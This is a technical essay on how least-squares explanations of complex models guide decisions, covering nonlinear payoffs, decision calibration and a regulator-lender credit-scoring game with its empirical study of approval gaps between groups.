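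If the decision maker can't rule out any true model, all of this arithmetic about size stops mattering for the guarantee. For any number c, the model φ + c·d has the explanation φ, and the average payoff under it is

U(φ + c·d, a) = U(φ, a) + c·E[d²].

The payoff goes to minus infinity as c does. In the training example, adding c·g(x) to the flat model makes the payoff from adopting 0.10 + 0.48c, which is −0.14 at c = −0.5 and −4.70 at c = −10. Only a limit on the residual would bound the payoff from below. Without one, the explanation guarantees nothing about any action whose weight is not an intelligible model, and it isn't robustly useful for that action.

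Declining still guarantees a payoff of 0, so a decision maker who insists on guarantees will always decline, as they would have without an explanation. They will decline even when everyone gains 0.5 and adopting is right.

The guarantee disappears however small the unexplained part of the weight is. If the weight is x + 0.01x², which is nearly a straight line, someone who believes the explanation x − 1/6 of the model x² misjudges the payoff by only 0.01/180, or about 0.00006. Yet the payoff they can guarantee from adopting the model is minus infinity, just as it is for the policymaker who counts only the worst-off fifth. Anyone who finds this absurd is objecting to how severe a standard robust usefulness is. The error formula is a better guide to how much harm a slightly wrong weight will do in practice.

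### Explaining the model on the wrong population

If the weight is never negative, there is another way to describe the failure. Let W be the average weight, and imagine a second population in which each input occurs w(x)/W times as often as in the actual one. Then

E[w·f] = W · (mean output in the second population).

Giving some people more weight affects an average in the same way as having more of them in the population. The policymaker who counts only people with x above 0.8 is therefore averaging over a population of only those people. The analyst fitted the line to everyone, so it explains the model the policymaker is using, but over a different population from the one the policymaker cares about.

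The humped model shows how much this can matter. Its least-squares line is the constant 0.5 when fitted to the whole population and 2.42 − 2.4x when fitted to the worst-off fifth alone. Both are correct least-squares explanations of the same function. At x = 0.9, the middle of the worst-off group, the second line gives 0.26, the group's true average. Fitting the line to the people who matter to the policymaker would thus have avoided the mistake, at least if the analyst knew the policymaker's weights.

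The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) illustrates the same point with the function x². The best line is x − 1/6 if inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the constant 1/3 if they are uniform on [−1, 1], and −x − 1/6 if they are uniform on [−1, 0]. Buja and colleagues state the general rule that the best line depends on the distribution of inputs if and only if the true function is nonlinear. When the true model is a straight line, the residual is zero, so no weight can do harm.

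Buja and colleagues add that two studies with the same variables and the same regression can report different slopes without contradicting each other, if their inputs are concentrated in different places. This is easy to spot with one input, but they warn that with several it becomes almost impossible to diagnose from summaries of each input taken separately. A policymaker who checks that a study's participants had the right average age and income could still be looking at the wrong population.

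The equivalence also works in the other direction. Suppose the payoff is separable, but the analyst fitted the line to one population and the decision maker will face another. The mean output in the new population is an average over the old population, with each input weighted by the density ratio, which is how many times more common that input is in the new population than in the old. By the criterion, the old line gives the right mean for every true model exactly when the density ratio is an intelligible model.

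For example, suppose the old population is uniform on [0, 1] and the new one has density 2x, so high inputs are more common. The density ratio is then 2x, which is linear. In the new population, the mean of x² is 1/2, and the mean of the old explanation, x − 1/6, is also 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. The best linear fit is now 1.2x − 0.3, but the old line still has the right mean. If the density were 3x² instead, the mean of x² would be 0.6 and the old line would give 0.583. When populations differ, the old explanation still gives the right average if the density ratio has a shape that the decision maker understands. Most ratios do not have such a shape, and Yang and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that even a tiny mismatch can remove the guarantee.

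A new population can include inputs that never occurred in the old one, and reweighting the old population can't account for them. For example, the line x − 1/6, fitted on [0, 1], gives a mean of −2/3 for a population on [−1, 0], where the model's true mean is 1/3. There is no density ratio in this case, and no property of the fit limits the error.

When the weights change sign, inputs with positive weights have to be considered separately from those with negative weights. In the speed example, the weights are positive on dry and wet days and negative on icy ones. The average payoff is therefore 1.75 times the mean extra speed on dry and wet days, weighted towards dry ones, minus 0.35 times the extra speed on ice. For the car in the table, this is 1.75 × 1 − 0.35 × 7 = −0.70. The regulator needs to know how the car behaves in each set of conditions, but a line fitted to all days together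 mixes the two.

Statisticians have tested a version of the criterion on real data. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) look for predictions made from one population that can be used in others. They require the prediction errors to average to nearly zero under each weight on a chosen list. A least-squares line meets this requirement exactly for all straight-line weights. Kim and colleagues prove that the predicted mean for a new population is nearly right if the list contains the weight that turns the old population into the new one, and that otherwise the error grows with the distance between that weight and the list. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this result to a broader class of problems and measures the distance by root-mean-square, as the limit above does for the unexplained part of the weight.

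In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues predicted 15-year mortality in one large American health survey using data from another. The surveys sampled different mixes of people, and mortality was 27.7 per cent in the source survey and 17.6 per cent in the target. A random forest, a standard machine learning model, overestimated mortality in the target by 1.1 percentage points. After they corrected the forest for a list of weights, the error fell to 0.5 points. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true mortality was 2.2 per cent, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8, but for people aged 75 and over it rose from 0.5 points to 2.2.

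The second experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to the criterion itself. They took survey data on voting and created artificial target populations that differed more and more from the source. Some of the differences came from smooth formulas and others from decision trees, which divide people into groups and treat everyone in a group alike. Predictions corrected with tree-shaped weights stayed accurate when the population changed in a tree-shaped way, but had considerable errors when it changed smoothly. The correction worked for the kind of weight it was built for. Similarly, a straight line works for a decision maker whose weights are straight lines but fails one who cares only about the people above a cut-off.

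## What goes wrong when the payoff is not linear in the output?

When a payoff is nonlinear in the output, the spread of the outputs matters as well as their mean. A least-squares fit keeps the mean but loses some of the spread.

The flat and humped models of the training scheme show this in another setting. Let x be the time of day, from 0 at sunrise to 1 at sunset, and let y be the power a plant supplies to a village's grid. A small hydroelectric plant supplies a steady 0.5. A solar plant supplies 3x(1 − x), which rises from 0 at sunrise to 0.75 at noon and falls back to 0 at sunset. The least-squares line for each plant is the constant 0.5.

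### Thresholds, escalating harm and risk aversion

The village must decide whether to connect the plant, and its payoff is 0 if it refuses. Each unit of power is worth 1, but whenever the power exceeds 0.7, the line overloads and the payoff falls by 3. The hydroelectric plant never overloads the line. The solar plant overloads it between x = 0.371 and x = 0.629, about 26 per cent of the day. Connecting is therefore worth 0.5 with the hydroelectric plant and 0.5 − 3 × 0.258, or about −0.27, with the solar plant. The village sees the same explanation in both cases, so any rule it follows will lead to the wrong choice in one of them.

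The harm can also grow smoothly with the power, y. Suppose wear on the line costs 1.8y². The average of y² is 0.25 for the steady plant and 0.30 for the solar one.

| Payoff from connecting | Steady plant | Solar plant |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| y, minus 3 whenever y exceeds 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| y − 1.8y² | 0.05 | −0.04 |

Risk aversion has the same effect. Suppose the output is now what a household can spend at each point in the year, either a steady 0.5 or a harvest income with the humped shape. At the elasticity of 1.0 that British appraisal guidance uses, utility is the logarithm of spending. Average utility is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for the steady income and ln 3 − 2 ≈ −0.90 for the seasonal one, the same as for a steady income of about 0.41. A household with the seasonal income would therefore gain by swapping it for a steady 0.45, while a household with the steady 0.5 would lose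 by the same swap.

### What least squares does to the spread

For the square of the output, the error has an exact size. Writing the true model as the explanation plus the residual, f = φ + r, gives

E[f²] = E[φ²] + 2E[φ·r] + E[r²] = E[φ²] + E[r²],

because the residual is orthogonal to the explanation. Someone who takes the explanation for the true model (a literal reader) underestimates the average of y² by E[r²], which is 0.05 for the solar plant.

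With an input-weighted payoff, a decision maker could avoid the error by luck, or by understanding models of the same shape as the weight. Here, the error disappears only if E[r²] is zero, which requires the explanation to fit perfectly. The intelligible models have finitely many dimensions, so there is always some true model outside them. A village that understood quadratics would avoid the error for this solar plant, but not for one whose output has three peaks. Understanding more models still makes the error smaller.

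The explanation always understates the average of y², but it doesn't always make a model look safer. Suppose the true model is x², its line is x − 1/6, and the payoff counts only losses, so it equals y when y is negative and 0 otherwise. The true output is never negative, so the true average loss is zero. But the line is negative for the lowest sixth of inputs, so a reader who takes it literally expects an average loss of 1/72, about 0.014.

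### A wrong payoff estimate is not always a wrong choice

Suppose the grid operator must announce a single figure a for the plant's power and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from the actual power at each moment. The payoff is −(y − a)². Its average under the true model is

U(f, a) = −E[f²] + 2a·E[f] − a².

The explanation leaves the last two terms unchanged but makes the first too high by E[r²]. The literal reader therefore overestimates every action's payoff by the same amount.

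| Announced figure | Steady plant | Solar plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The literal reader still chooses correctly, because 0.5 is the best of the three figures for both plants. The −y² term in the payoff makes Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues fail, but the conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds because that term is the same for every action. The literal reader needs the *difference* in payoff between any two actions to be separable. Here that difference is 2(a − a′)y − a² + a′², which is linear in y.

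This safety is lost if the penalty is the plain distance |y − a| instead of its square, because the best figure to announce is then the median output, which is 0.5 for the steady plant and 0.5625 for the solar one. The loss is small in this case, since announcing 0.5 for the solar plant gives an average penalty of 0.192, against 0.188 for the median. The safety is also lost if the operator is given an action without the common term. Suppose the operator can pay a flat fee of 0.03 and announce nothing. A literal reader expects no penalty from announcing 0.5 and so declines to pay the fee, but for the solar plant the average penalty is 0.05, so paying the fee would be better.

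### When caution does worse

A cautious reader compares actions by their lowest payoff across the models consistent with the explanation. This reader does as well as a literal reader when payoffs are separable, but can do worse with the squared penalty.

Adding c times the function g from the training example to the constant 0.5 leaves the explanation unchanged, but the average payoff from announcing a figure a becomes −(0.5 − a)² − c²/5. Because c can be arbitrarily large, this payoff has no lower bound, whatever figure the reader announces. The cautious reader therefore ranks all figures equally and might announce 0.3, even though its average payoff is 0.04 lower than that of 0.5 under every model consistent with the explanation. The literal reader avoids 0.3 without considering other models.

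Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to judging actions by their lowest payoff, which is that the rule depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. Here it depends only on models so bad that no announcement makes a visible difference. A cautious reader can fix this by measuring how far each action falls short of the best action within each model. By that test, 0.5 never falls short. A known limit on E[r²] would also work, because it would lower all the worst cases by the same amount without changing their order.

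A cautious decision maker can still benefit from an explanation when the payoff is nonlinear. If the penalty for an overload is 0.4 instead of 3, connecting the plant yields at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under every consistent model, because the mean output is always 0.5 and the penalty can't exceed 0.4. Without an explanation, the village could guarantee only 0, by refusing. The explanation is therefore robustly useful even though the payoff is not separable. An explanation can also be robustly useful when the payoff curves upwards. If the payoff is y + y², the residual can't lower the average payoff, so no consistent model gives a lower payoff than the explanation itself.

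### Explaining features of the output

The standard remedy is to change what the analyst explains. Many nonlinear payoffs are linear in some list of features of the output:

u(x, y, a) = v(x, a) + s₁(y)·b₁(a) + … + sₘ(y)·bₘ(a).

The features s₁ to sₘ might be y, y² and an indicator that equals 1 when y exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The analyst calculates every feature at every input, treats the list of feature values as the model's output, and fits a least-squares line to each feature. The payoff is linear in this new output with weights that don't vary with the input, so both positive theorems hold again. All the fitted lines are flat for the two plants.

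| Feature | Steady plant | Solar plant |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| y² | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 if y exceeds 0.7 | 0 | 0.258 |

The village can now calculate 0.5 − 3 × 0.258 and refuse the solar plant. It couldn't have calculated the last two rows from the first, because squaring the explanation of y gives 0.25 for both plants, so the analyst must calculate the features before fitting anything.

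Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, analyses a controller that pushes a system towards a target while a random disturbance W pushes it off course. The payoff falls with the squared distance from the target, and the averages of W and W² are enough to calculate the expected payoff of every possible push. The average of W² has coefficient −1 in Preciado's formula whatever the controller does, so including W² as a second feature corrects the payoff estimate but never changes the choice, as with the grid operator's squared penalty.

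The features have to fit the decision maker's payoff. Knowing whether output exceeds 0.7 does not help a village whose power line overloads at 0.6, a level the solar plant exceeds for 45 per cent of the day. If the analyst knows the payoff exactly, the shortest list of features has one per action, which is the payoff from that action. The regulator of self-driving cars received this when the output was defined as net benefit. A longer list is needed when one explanation has to serve people with different payoffs, or a person whose payoff will change.

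In *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024) work out how long the list has to be. Their example is a retailer who buys t units of stock at a wholesale price of c each and sells as many as demand y allows at a price of 1 each. The loss is c·t − min(t, y), and c changes from day to day. They call a list of averages sufficient for a family of losses if it determines a nearly optimal action for every loss in the family. For losses of the form (y − t)ᵖ with p even, the averages of y, y², …, yᵖ are sufficient.

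For broader families of losses, the number of features needed depends on the acceptable error ε. With a single output between 0 and 1, about 1/ε features are needed, and are enough, to cover all losses that change no faster than a fixed rate. If the losses are also convex, about 1/ε^(2/3) are enough. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 that is 100 features in the first case and 22 in the second. A penalty that jumps, like the overload cost, changes faster than any fixed rate. One indicator feature is enough to handle it if the analyst knows where the jump is, but these results don't cover jumps in unknown places.

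The problem is much harder when there are several outputs. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) gives guarantees for decision makers with nonlinear losses over many outputs, but in general the amount of data its method needs grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Less data is needed for particular families of functions that economists use.

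### Decision calibration

Computer scientists have studied how demanding this remedy is when predictions are made case by case, for example when a doctor gets one for each patient. The central idea, decision calibration, comes from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a given prediction, the outcomes match it on average. If the prediction lists a probability for each class of disease, the data needed to check this for every possible list grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues require only that the predictions let the people who act on them estimate their average loss correctly, which takes data that grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. The loss can take any value for each class, because a loss over finitely many classes is always linear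 in one indicator per class.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, extend the idea to outputs that vary continuously. They predict the average of each feature in each case and combine these into an estimated loss ℓ̂(x, a) for every action. The estimates are decision calibrated if

E[ℓ(k(x), y)] = E[ℓ̂(x, k(x))]

for every loss function ℓ in a given family and every decision rule k in a given set, where k(x) is the action that the rule picks in case x. The left side is the loss that the rule really causes on average, and the right side is the loss that its user expects.

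This condition concerns payoff levels, but it also limits how much a decision maker can lose by choosing according to the estimates. Suppose the estimated and actual losses never differ by more than ε. Someone who picks the action with the lowest estimated loss in each case then does at most 2ε worse than if they had followed the rule that suits any other loss function in the family, because their own rule has the lowest estimated loss and each of the two estimates is wrong by at most ε. The converse doesn't hold, since the grid operator chose correctly despite a wrong estimate.

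Zhao and colleagues treat accurate loss estimates as valuable in themselves, because a hospital has to prepare for the losses it will incur and may never learn what happened to all its patients. They tested such estimates on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with a hospital that decides whether to treat. The true loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied, but the two almost matched after recalibration. In a wider test with 500 random loss functions and three actions, recalibration narrowed the gap between expected and true loss but only slightly reduced the true loss. So recalibration mainly improved the hospital's estimate of its losses, and its choices were already nearly as good without it.

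Decision calibration also removes the difference between how literal and cautious readers act. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a decision maker who knows only that the forecasts pass certain tests and prepares for the worst outcomes compatible with that. If the tests include those for decision calibration, the cautious policy is to act as if the forecast were correct, and adding further tests doesn't change this.

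Models trained to minimise squared error usually pass only a weaker test, that their errors are uncorrelated with their predictions. Trusting the forecasts then differs from the cautious policy. When Kiyani and colleagues simulated staffing decisions with data from a bicycle-sharing scheme, trusting the forecasts earned 0.474 on ordinary test data and the cautious policy earned 0.463. Under the outcomes most harmful to the trusting policy, it earned 0.393 and the cautious policy earned 0.412. All of this assumes payoffs that are linear in the outcome. Kiyani and colleagues note that features can make some nonlinear payoffs linear, but that the list of features is not always short enough to be practical.

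### What a long list of features costs

The list of features can be infinite even for simple payoffs. For example, Tang and colleagues consider a payoff with a kink, where each unit of consumption is worth k₁ up to a level c and k₂ beyond it. The payoff from consuming y is k₂·y + (k₁ − k₂)·min(y, c), so the two features y and min(y, c) are enough if c is known. If c can take any value, the list must include min(y, c) for every possible c.

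Tang and colleagues prove that when people respond exactly, always picking the action with the lowest estimated loss, just checking whether predictions are decision calibrated takes at least on the order of √m samples, where m is the number of features. The proof compares two worlds. In both, there are m equally likely predictions, and every outcome is slightly above or below its prediction. In the first world, a separate coin toss decides the direction for each observation, so the predictions are right on average. In the second, a single toss for each prediction decides the direction for all observations with that prediction.

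The predictions in the second world are therefore systematically wrong, and the errors can harm some decision maker. Even with only two actions, there is a loss function for every way of dividing the m predictions into two groups, including those that are too high and those that are too low. But an observer can tell the worlds apart only after seeing the same prediction twice. This takes about √m draws, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

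The square root grows slowly, so the result matters little to someone with ten or even ten thousand features, but it does matter for lists that are exponentially long or infinite. It also applies to checking whether a forecaster is calibrated, not to learning a calibrated one. A forecaster who always predicts the overall average is uninformative but perfectly calibrated, and needs no check. However, the known methods for improving an informative forecaster all check it repeatedly.

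Tang and colleagues avoid the barrier by assuming that people respond smoothly. A decision maker picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × estimated loss), as in a standard economic model of people who make mistakes, and so makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If two actions have estimated losses of 0.4 and 0.5, the better one is chosen 73 per cent of the time at β = 10 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 50. An exact response can flip in many cases at once after a tiny change in the loss function, but a smooth one shifts gradually, so a check on one sample also covers many similar loss functions. About 1/ε⁴ samples, regardless of m, are then enough to correct any initial forecaster to within ε without raising its squared error.

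With A actions, the smoothing assumption can increase the loss by up to (ln A + 1)/β. Halving this bound requires doubling β, which raises the number of samples in the theorem on checking sixteenfold, because that number grows with β⁴. The number of samples does not depend on the number of features, but it becomes very large as people approach the exact response.

The barrier and the smoothing don't matter to someone who must choose one action for all inputs. Every decision rule is then constant, so decision calibration requires only the right mean for each feature, which least squares supplies. If the means must be estimated from a sample, a standard inequality that Tang and colleagues use in their proofs bounds the error by an amount that does not depend on m. For feature vectors of length at most 1, about 3,000 observations are enough to estimate the whole vector of means to within 0.1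 with 95 per cent confidence, whether it has three entries or infinitely many.

Tang and colleagues say that their predicted features may mean little to a decision maker, so they hide the features and report only the estimated loss of each action. The remaining difficulty is that a person who receives those estimates can choose well but no longer has an account of how the output depends on the input.

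## Can an explanation be aimed at what the payoff needs?

The analyst has to explain different outputs when the payoff is nonlinear in the output. For an input-weighted payoff, the analyst can keep the same output and change the regression, either by adding the payoff's weight as a variable or by fitting the line to a different population.

### Adding the weight to the regression

The policymaker in the earlier example counts only people with x above 0.8, and the flat and humped models of the training scheme both have the explanation 0.5. Suppose the analyst now regresses each model on x and on an indicator h(x), which equals 1 when x is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

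For the flat model nothing changes, because the coefficient on h is zero. For the humped model, 0.5 − 0.5·g(x), the coefficient is the inner product of the model with the part of h that a straight line misses, divided by the mean square of that part. The best line for h is 0.96x − 0.28, and the mean square of what it misses is 0.0832. Since g is orthogonal to every line, the inner product is −0.5 × 0.2 × 0.48 = −0.048. The coefficient is therefore −0.048/0.0832 ≈ −0.577, and the full explanation is

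0.338 + 0.554x − 0.577h(x).

Above 0.8, this averages 0.26, the group's true average gain. At a cost of 0.4, the policymaker now sees that adopting has a net payoff of −0.14 and declines. The repair works for every true model because the weight is now an intelligible model.

The explanation's averages are right, but it is still inaccurate for individuals. Just below x = 0.8 it gives a gain of 0.78, and just above 0.8 it gives 0.20, while the true gain on both sides is 0.48.

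The one extra variable works for any policymaker whose weight combines a constant, x and h, including one who counts the worst-off fifth double or triple. It doesn't work for one who counts only people above 0.95. The explanation predicts an average gain of 0.30 for that group, but the true average is 0.07.

Each new weight adds a coefficient unless it is a combination of the weights already included. A decision maker who takes the explanation at face value and compares A actions needs at most A − 1 extra variables, because only differences between weights matter. A public with many different views needs more. Ten indicators, one for each tenth of the population, would be enough for everyone whose weights are constant within each tenth, but no finite list covers every possible cut-off. The decision maker also has to understand the result, and the theory takes the set of intelligible models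 as given, so it doesn't establish whether a person who understands a line also understands a line with a jump in it.

Sometimes the analyst can leave out x and use only a constant and the weight. The average payoff then depends on two numbers, the mean output and the slope on the weight:

E[w·f] = E[w]·E[f] + slope × Var(w).

For the transport regulator, the value of an extra mile per hour has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 3.84 over a usual year. The car's mean extra speed is 1.3 mph, and the slope of its extra speed on the value of an extra mile per hour is −0.656. The average payoff is therefore 1.4 × 1.3 − 0.656 × 3.84 = −0.70, which is correct. The slope is also easy to interpret, since a negative value means the car tends to add more speed where extra speed is worth less.

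### Fitting the line to a different population

The other remedy, weighted least squares, needs no new variables. It chooses the intelligible model φ that minimises E[w·(f − φ)²]. The weighted residual then averages to zero, just as the residual does in an ordinary regression, so E[w·φ] = E[w·f]. For the policymaker who counts only x above 0.8, this method produces the earlier line 2.42 − 2.4x, and even a constant fitted this way would give the correct value of 0.26.

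The cost falls on everyone with other weights. The table gives the average gain that each explanation of the humped model implies.

| Explanation | Everyone | x above 0.8 | x above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Line fitted to everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Line plus indicator, fitted to everyone | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Line fitted to x above 0.8 | 1.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

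If the scheme cost 0.6, a policymaker who counts everyone equally should decline it, because the average gain is 0.50. But if they relied on the line in the last row, they would expect an average gain of 1.22 and adopt it. Milder weights cause a smaller error. If the worst-off fifth count double and everyone else counts once, the weighted line is 0.550 − 0.159x, and its mean over the whole population is 0.47 instead of 0.50.

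Actions with different weights need separate regressions, and the decision maker has to remember which line belongs to which action. If the weights change sign, the weighted sum of squares may have no minimum, as in the speed example.

Both remedies require the analyst to know the weights before fitting anything, and an analyst who knows them exactly could skip the explanation and recommend an action. Both also treat the true model as fixed, but in practice a model's owner often chooses it to serve their own aims, knowing what the explanation will cover.

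### A regulator who sees only a regression

Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess analyse this situation as a game in *Unpacking the Black Box* (last revised May 2024). A lender builds a credit score and a regulator oversees it. The score f(x) is the model's output, and the regulator sees only a least-squares regression of the score on a constant and a few chosen variables.

The regulator moves first. They can limit the lender to simple models, or allow any model and choose the variables for its explanation. Next, they fix the coefficients that the explanation must have. The lender then picks the score they like best among those that meet the requirement. In the general version of the game, the lender may know more about borrowers than the regulator. In the main results, both know the same facts, so the regulator's only disadvantage is that they can't fully take in a complex model.

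The lender and the regulator both have squared loss. Let f_L(x) be the probability that a borrower with inputs x repays. The lender wants accurate predictions, so it wants a small E[(f − f_L)²]. The regulator wants a small E[(f − f_R)²], where f_R is a different ideal score.

**Proposition 1.** The regulator controls the explained part of the score and the lender controls the rest. The lender chooses f = φ_R + r_L, where φ_R is the explanation of the regulator's ideal score and r_L is the residual of the lender's ideal score.

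To see why, split the score into its explanation and its residual, f = φ + r, and do the same for the lender's ideal. Residuals are orthogonal to intelligible models, so the lender's loss splits as well:

E[(f − f_L)²] = E[(φ − φ_L)²] + E[(r − r_L)²].

The regulator's rule fixes the first term. The lender can make the second term zero by setting r = r_L, whatever the rule is.

Many scores satisfy the rule, and some are terrible, so a regulator who insisted on a guarantee across all of them would get nothing from the explanation. But this regulator knows what the lender wants and can work out which of those scores the lender will choose.

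The regulator's remaining loss is E[(r_L − r_R)²], where r_R is the residual of their own ideal. The difference r_L − r_R is the part of the disagreement, f_L − f_R, that the explanation's variables don't capture. If the rules allow only simple models, the lender has no residual to choose and the score is φ_R. The regulator then loses E[r_R²], which comes from the part of their ideal that simple models can't capture.

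**Theorem 1.** If the two sides have different ideal scores, the regulator does better with a complex model and an explanation than with a simple model exactly when

E[(r_L − r_R)²] < E[r_R²],

that is, when the disagreement is easier to explain than the regulator's ideal. The simple model and the explanation may use different variables, in which case each residual comes from its own regression.

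The theorem also covers two sides who want the same score for each person but care about different populations. *Unpacking the Black Box* gives the example of a hospital that buys a screening tool from a vendor whose patients differ from the hospital's. The best prediction for each patient is the same for both, so a vendor free to use a complex model has no reason to deviate from what the hospital wants, as long as the vendor's data include every type of patient the hospital sees. Allowing only simple models would create a conflict, because the best simple model depends on the population. The result ignores the limits of finite data, which can force even a complex model to fit some patients better at the expense of others.

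### Two yes-or-no variables

In the smallest version of the game, the two independent inputs are whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity line of credit (a loan facility secured on their house). The credit line is a sign of a reliable borrower in good times and of a risky one in a downturn. The lender cares about the average over good and bad times, while the regulator cares only about the downturn. *Explanations with a Purpose*, a set of lecture slides by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2023), uses this example to compare four policies.

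The numbers here are invented. Half of the applicants have a past default and 30 per cent have a credit line. The lender's ideal score has an average of 0.82. It falls by 0.20 with a past default and rises by 0.06 with a credit line, plus an interaction between the two with a coefficient of 0.10. The regulator's ideal has an average of 0.70 and falls by 0.10 with a credit line, and is otherwise the same. (With both inputs measured from their averages, the four terms are orthogonal, so each loss is a sum of squared differences times variances.)

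| Policy | Average | Effect of past default | Effect of credit line | Interaction | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.82 | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.0198 | 0 |
| Simple model using past default | 0.70 | −0.20 | none | none | 0.0026 | 0.0157 |
| Any model, explained by past default | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.0054 | 0.0144 |
| Any model, explained by credit line | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0198 |

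Past default accounts for most of the variation in the lender's score, but the lender and the regulator already agree about it. Explaining the score in terms of past default leaves the lender free to reward credit lines. By Theorem 1, the regulator would do better to insist on a simple model, because the disagreement about credit lines (0.16) is larger than the size of the effect the regulator wants them to have (0.10). Allowing the complex model with this explanation would be better for the regulator only if the interaction, which the simple model loses, were above about 0.25. An explanation in terms of credit lines gives the regulator everything they want, but the lender loses as much from it as the regulator loses from having no rule.

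### Targeting the disagreement

Explanation tools are usually designed to capture as much of a model's behaviour as possible. *Unpacking the Black Box* calls such a tool an agnostic explainer, here called a **general explainer**. For a given number of variables, it uses those that leave the smallest residual in the lender's ideal score. Theorem 2 shows that the regulator should instead use a **targeted explainer**, whose variables leave the smallest residual in the disagreement f_L − f_R, because the regulator's loss is the mean square of that residual.

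**Proposition 2** applies the idea to differences between groups. Suppose the regulator wants accurate scores but adds a penalty of λ times the gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. Let m(x) be the share of majority applicants among people with inputs x, and M their share overall. The gap can be written as

E[f(x)·(m(x) − M)] / (M(1 − M)).

This penalty is linear in the score, with a weight proportional to m(x) − M, so a concern for group differences is an input-weighted payoff. Adding the penalty to the squared loss and minimising at each x gives the regulator's ideal:

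f_R(x) = f_L(x) − λ(m(x) − M) / (2M(1 − M)).

Suppose the inputs reveal group membership, the majority is 80 per cent of applicants and λ is 0.02. The regulator would raise every minority score by 0.05 and lower every majority score by 0.0125, which narrows the gap by 6.25 percentage points.

The disagreement is proportional to m(x) − M. By Corollary 1, the best variables for the explanation are therefore those that best predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly. The choice of variables doesn't depend on λ. If group membership can be one of the variables, the explanation accounts for all of the disagreement, and the regulator only needs to fix each group's average score and can leave the lender free otherwise. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved this for lenders who are allowed to use group membership. The corollary extends it to lenders who aren't, in which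 case the regulator has to rely on correlated variables.

(Proposition 2 also restates the condition of Theorem 1 for this case, but the printed inequality multiplies the squared error in predicting group membership by λ/(2M(1 − M)). The factor should be squared, because it multiplies the disagreement before the squaring.)

The targeted explainer is the first remedy above with a limit on the number of variables. In the earlier error formula, E[d·r], a general explainer is meant to reduce r, the model's residual, and a targeted one is meant to reduce d, the unexplained part of the weight.

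### The credit study

*Unpacking the Black Box* tests these results on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The inputs are 518 variables from credit reports, and the score predicts whether the borrower will avoid default for 24 months. The models were built on four fifths of the files and tested on the rest. The complex models are boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The simple models are linear regressions on five variables, and the explanations also use five. The study infers from names and addresses that about 20 per cent of the people belong to a racial or ethnic minority. The scores do not use minority status.

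No lender or regulator took part. The study calculates each side's ideal score. It then uses Proposition 1 to find what the lender would choose, replacing the explained part of the lender's score with the corresponding part of the regulator's. Applicants with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 per cent count as approved.

| Score | Approval gap, points | Gap in average score, points | Mean squared error | Regulator's total loss |
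|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no rule | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 | 0.125 |
| The same, general explainer | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 | 0.117 |
| The same, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 | 0.115 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 | 0.130 |
| Regulator's simple model | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 | 0.125 |
| Regulator's complex model | −2.33 | 0.9 | 0.1077 | 0.111 |

Without a rule, majority applicants are about 4.5 percentage points more likely than minority applicants to get a loan. The general explainer reduces this gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted one reduces it to almost zero. The regulator's simple model does nearly as well as the general explainer, leaving a gap of 1.0 points. The paper's introduction gives 1.0 points as the reduction from a simple model, but its results show that this is the remaining gap, so the reduction is about 3.5 points. The simple model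 is less accurate, though. It accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in repayment, compared with 21 per cent for either explained model and 28 per cent for the lender's unrestricted one.

The regulator in the model minimises the squared error plus λ times the gap in average scores, rather than the approval gap. The paper gives no figure for λ, but the results imply one. With squared loss, the first small reduction in the gap adds almost no error and the last adds λ per unit, so the average increase is λ/2 per unit. Moving from the lender's complex model to the regulator's raises the squared error by 0.0143 and narrows the gap by 0.0921, which makes λ about 0.31. The last column of the table uses this value.

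By that measure, the general explainer achieves about 57 per cent of the improvement that full control would bring, and the targeted one about 66 per cent. Most of the targeted explainer's gain therefore comes from having any explanation to regulate. The simple model brings the regulator no gain over leaving the lender alone.

The two explainers use different variables. The general one mostly uses measures of past credit problems, such as the share of accounts that were ever overdue. The targeted one includes the average credit limit and whether people pay off their cards in full, which reflect access to credit. The pattern is the same with ten or twenty variables instead of five.

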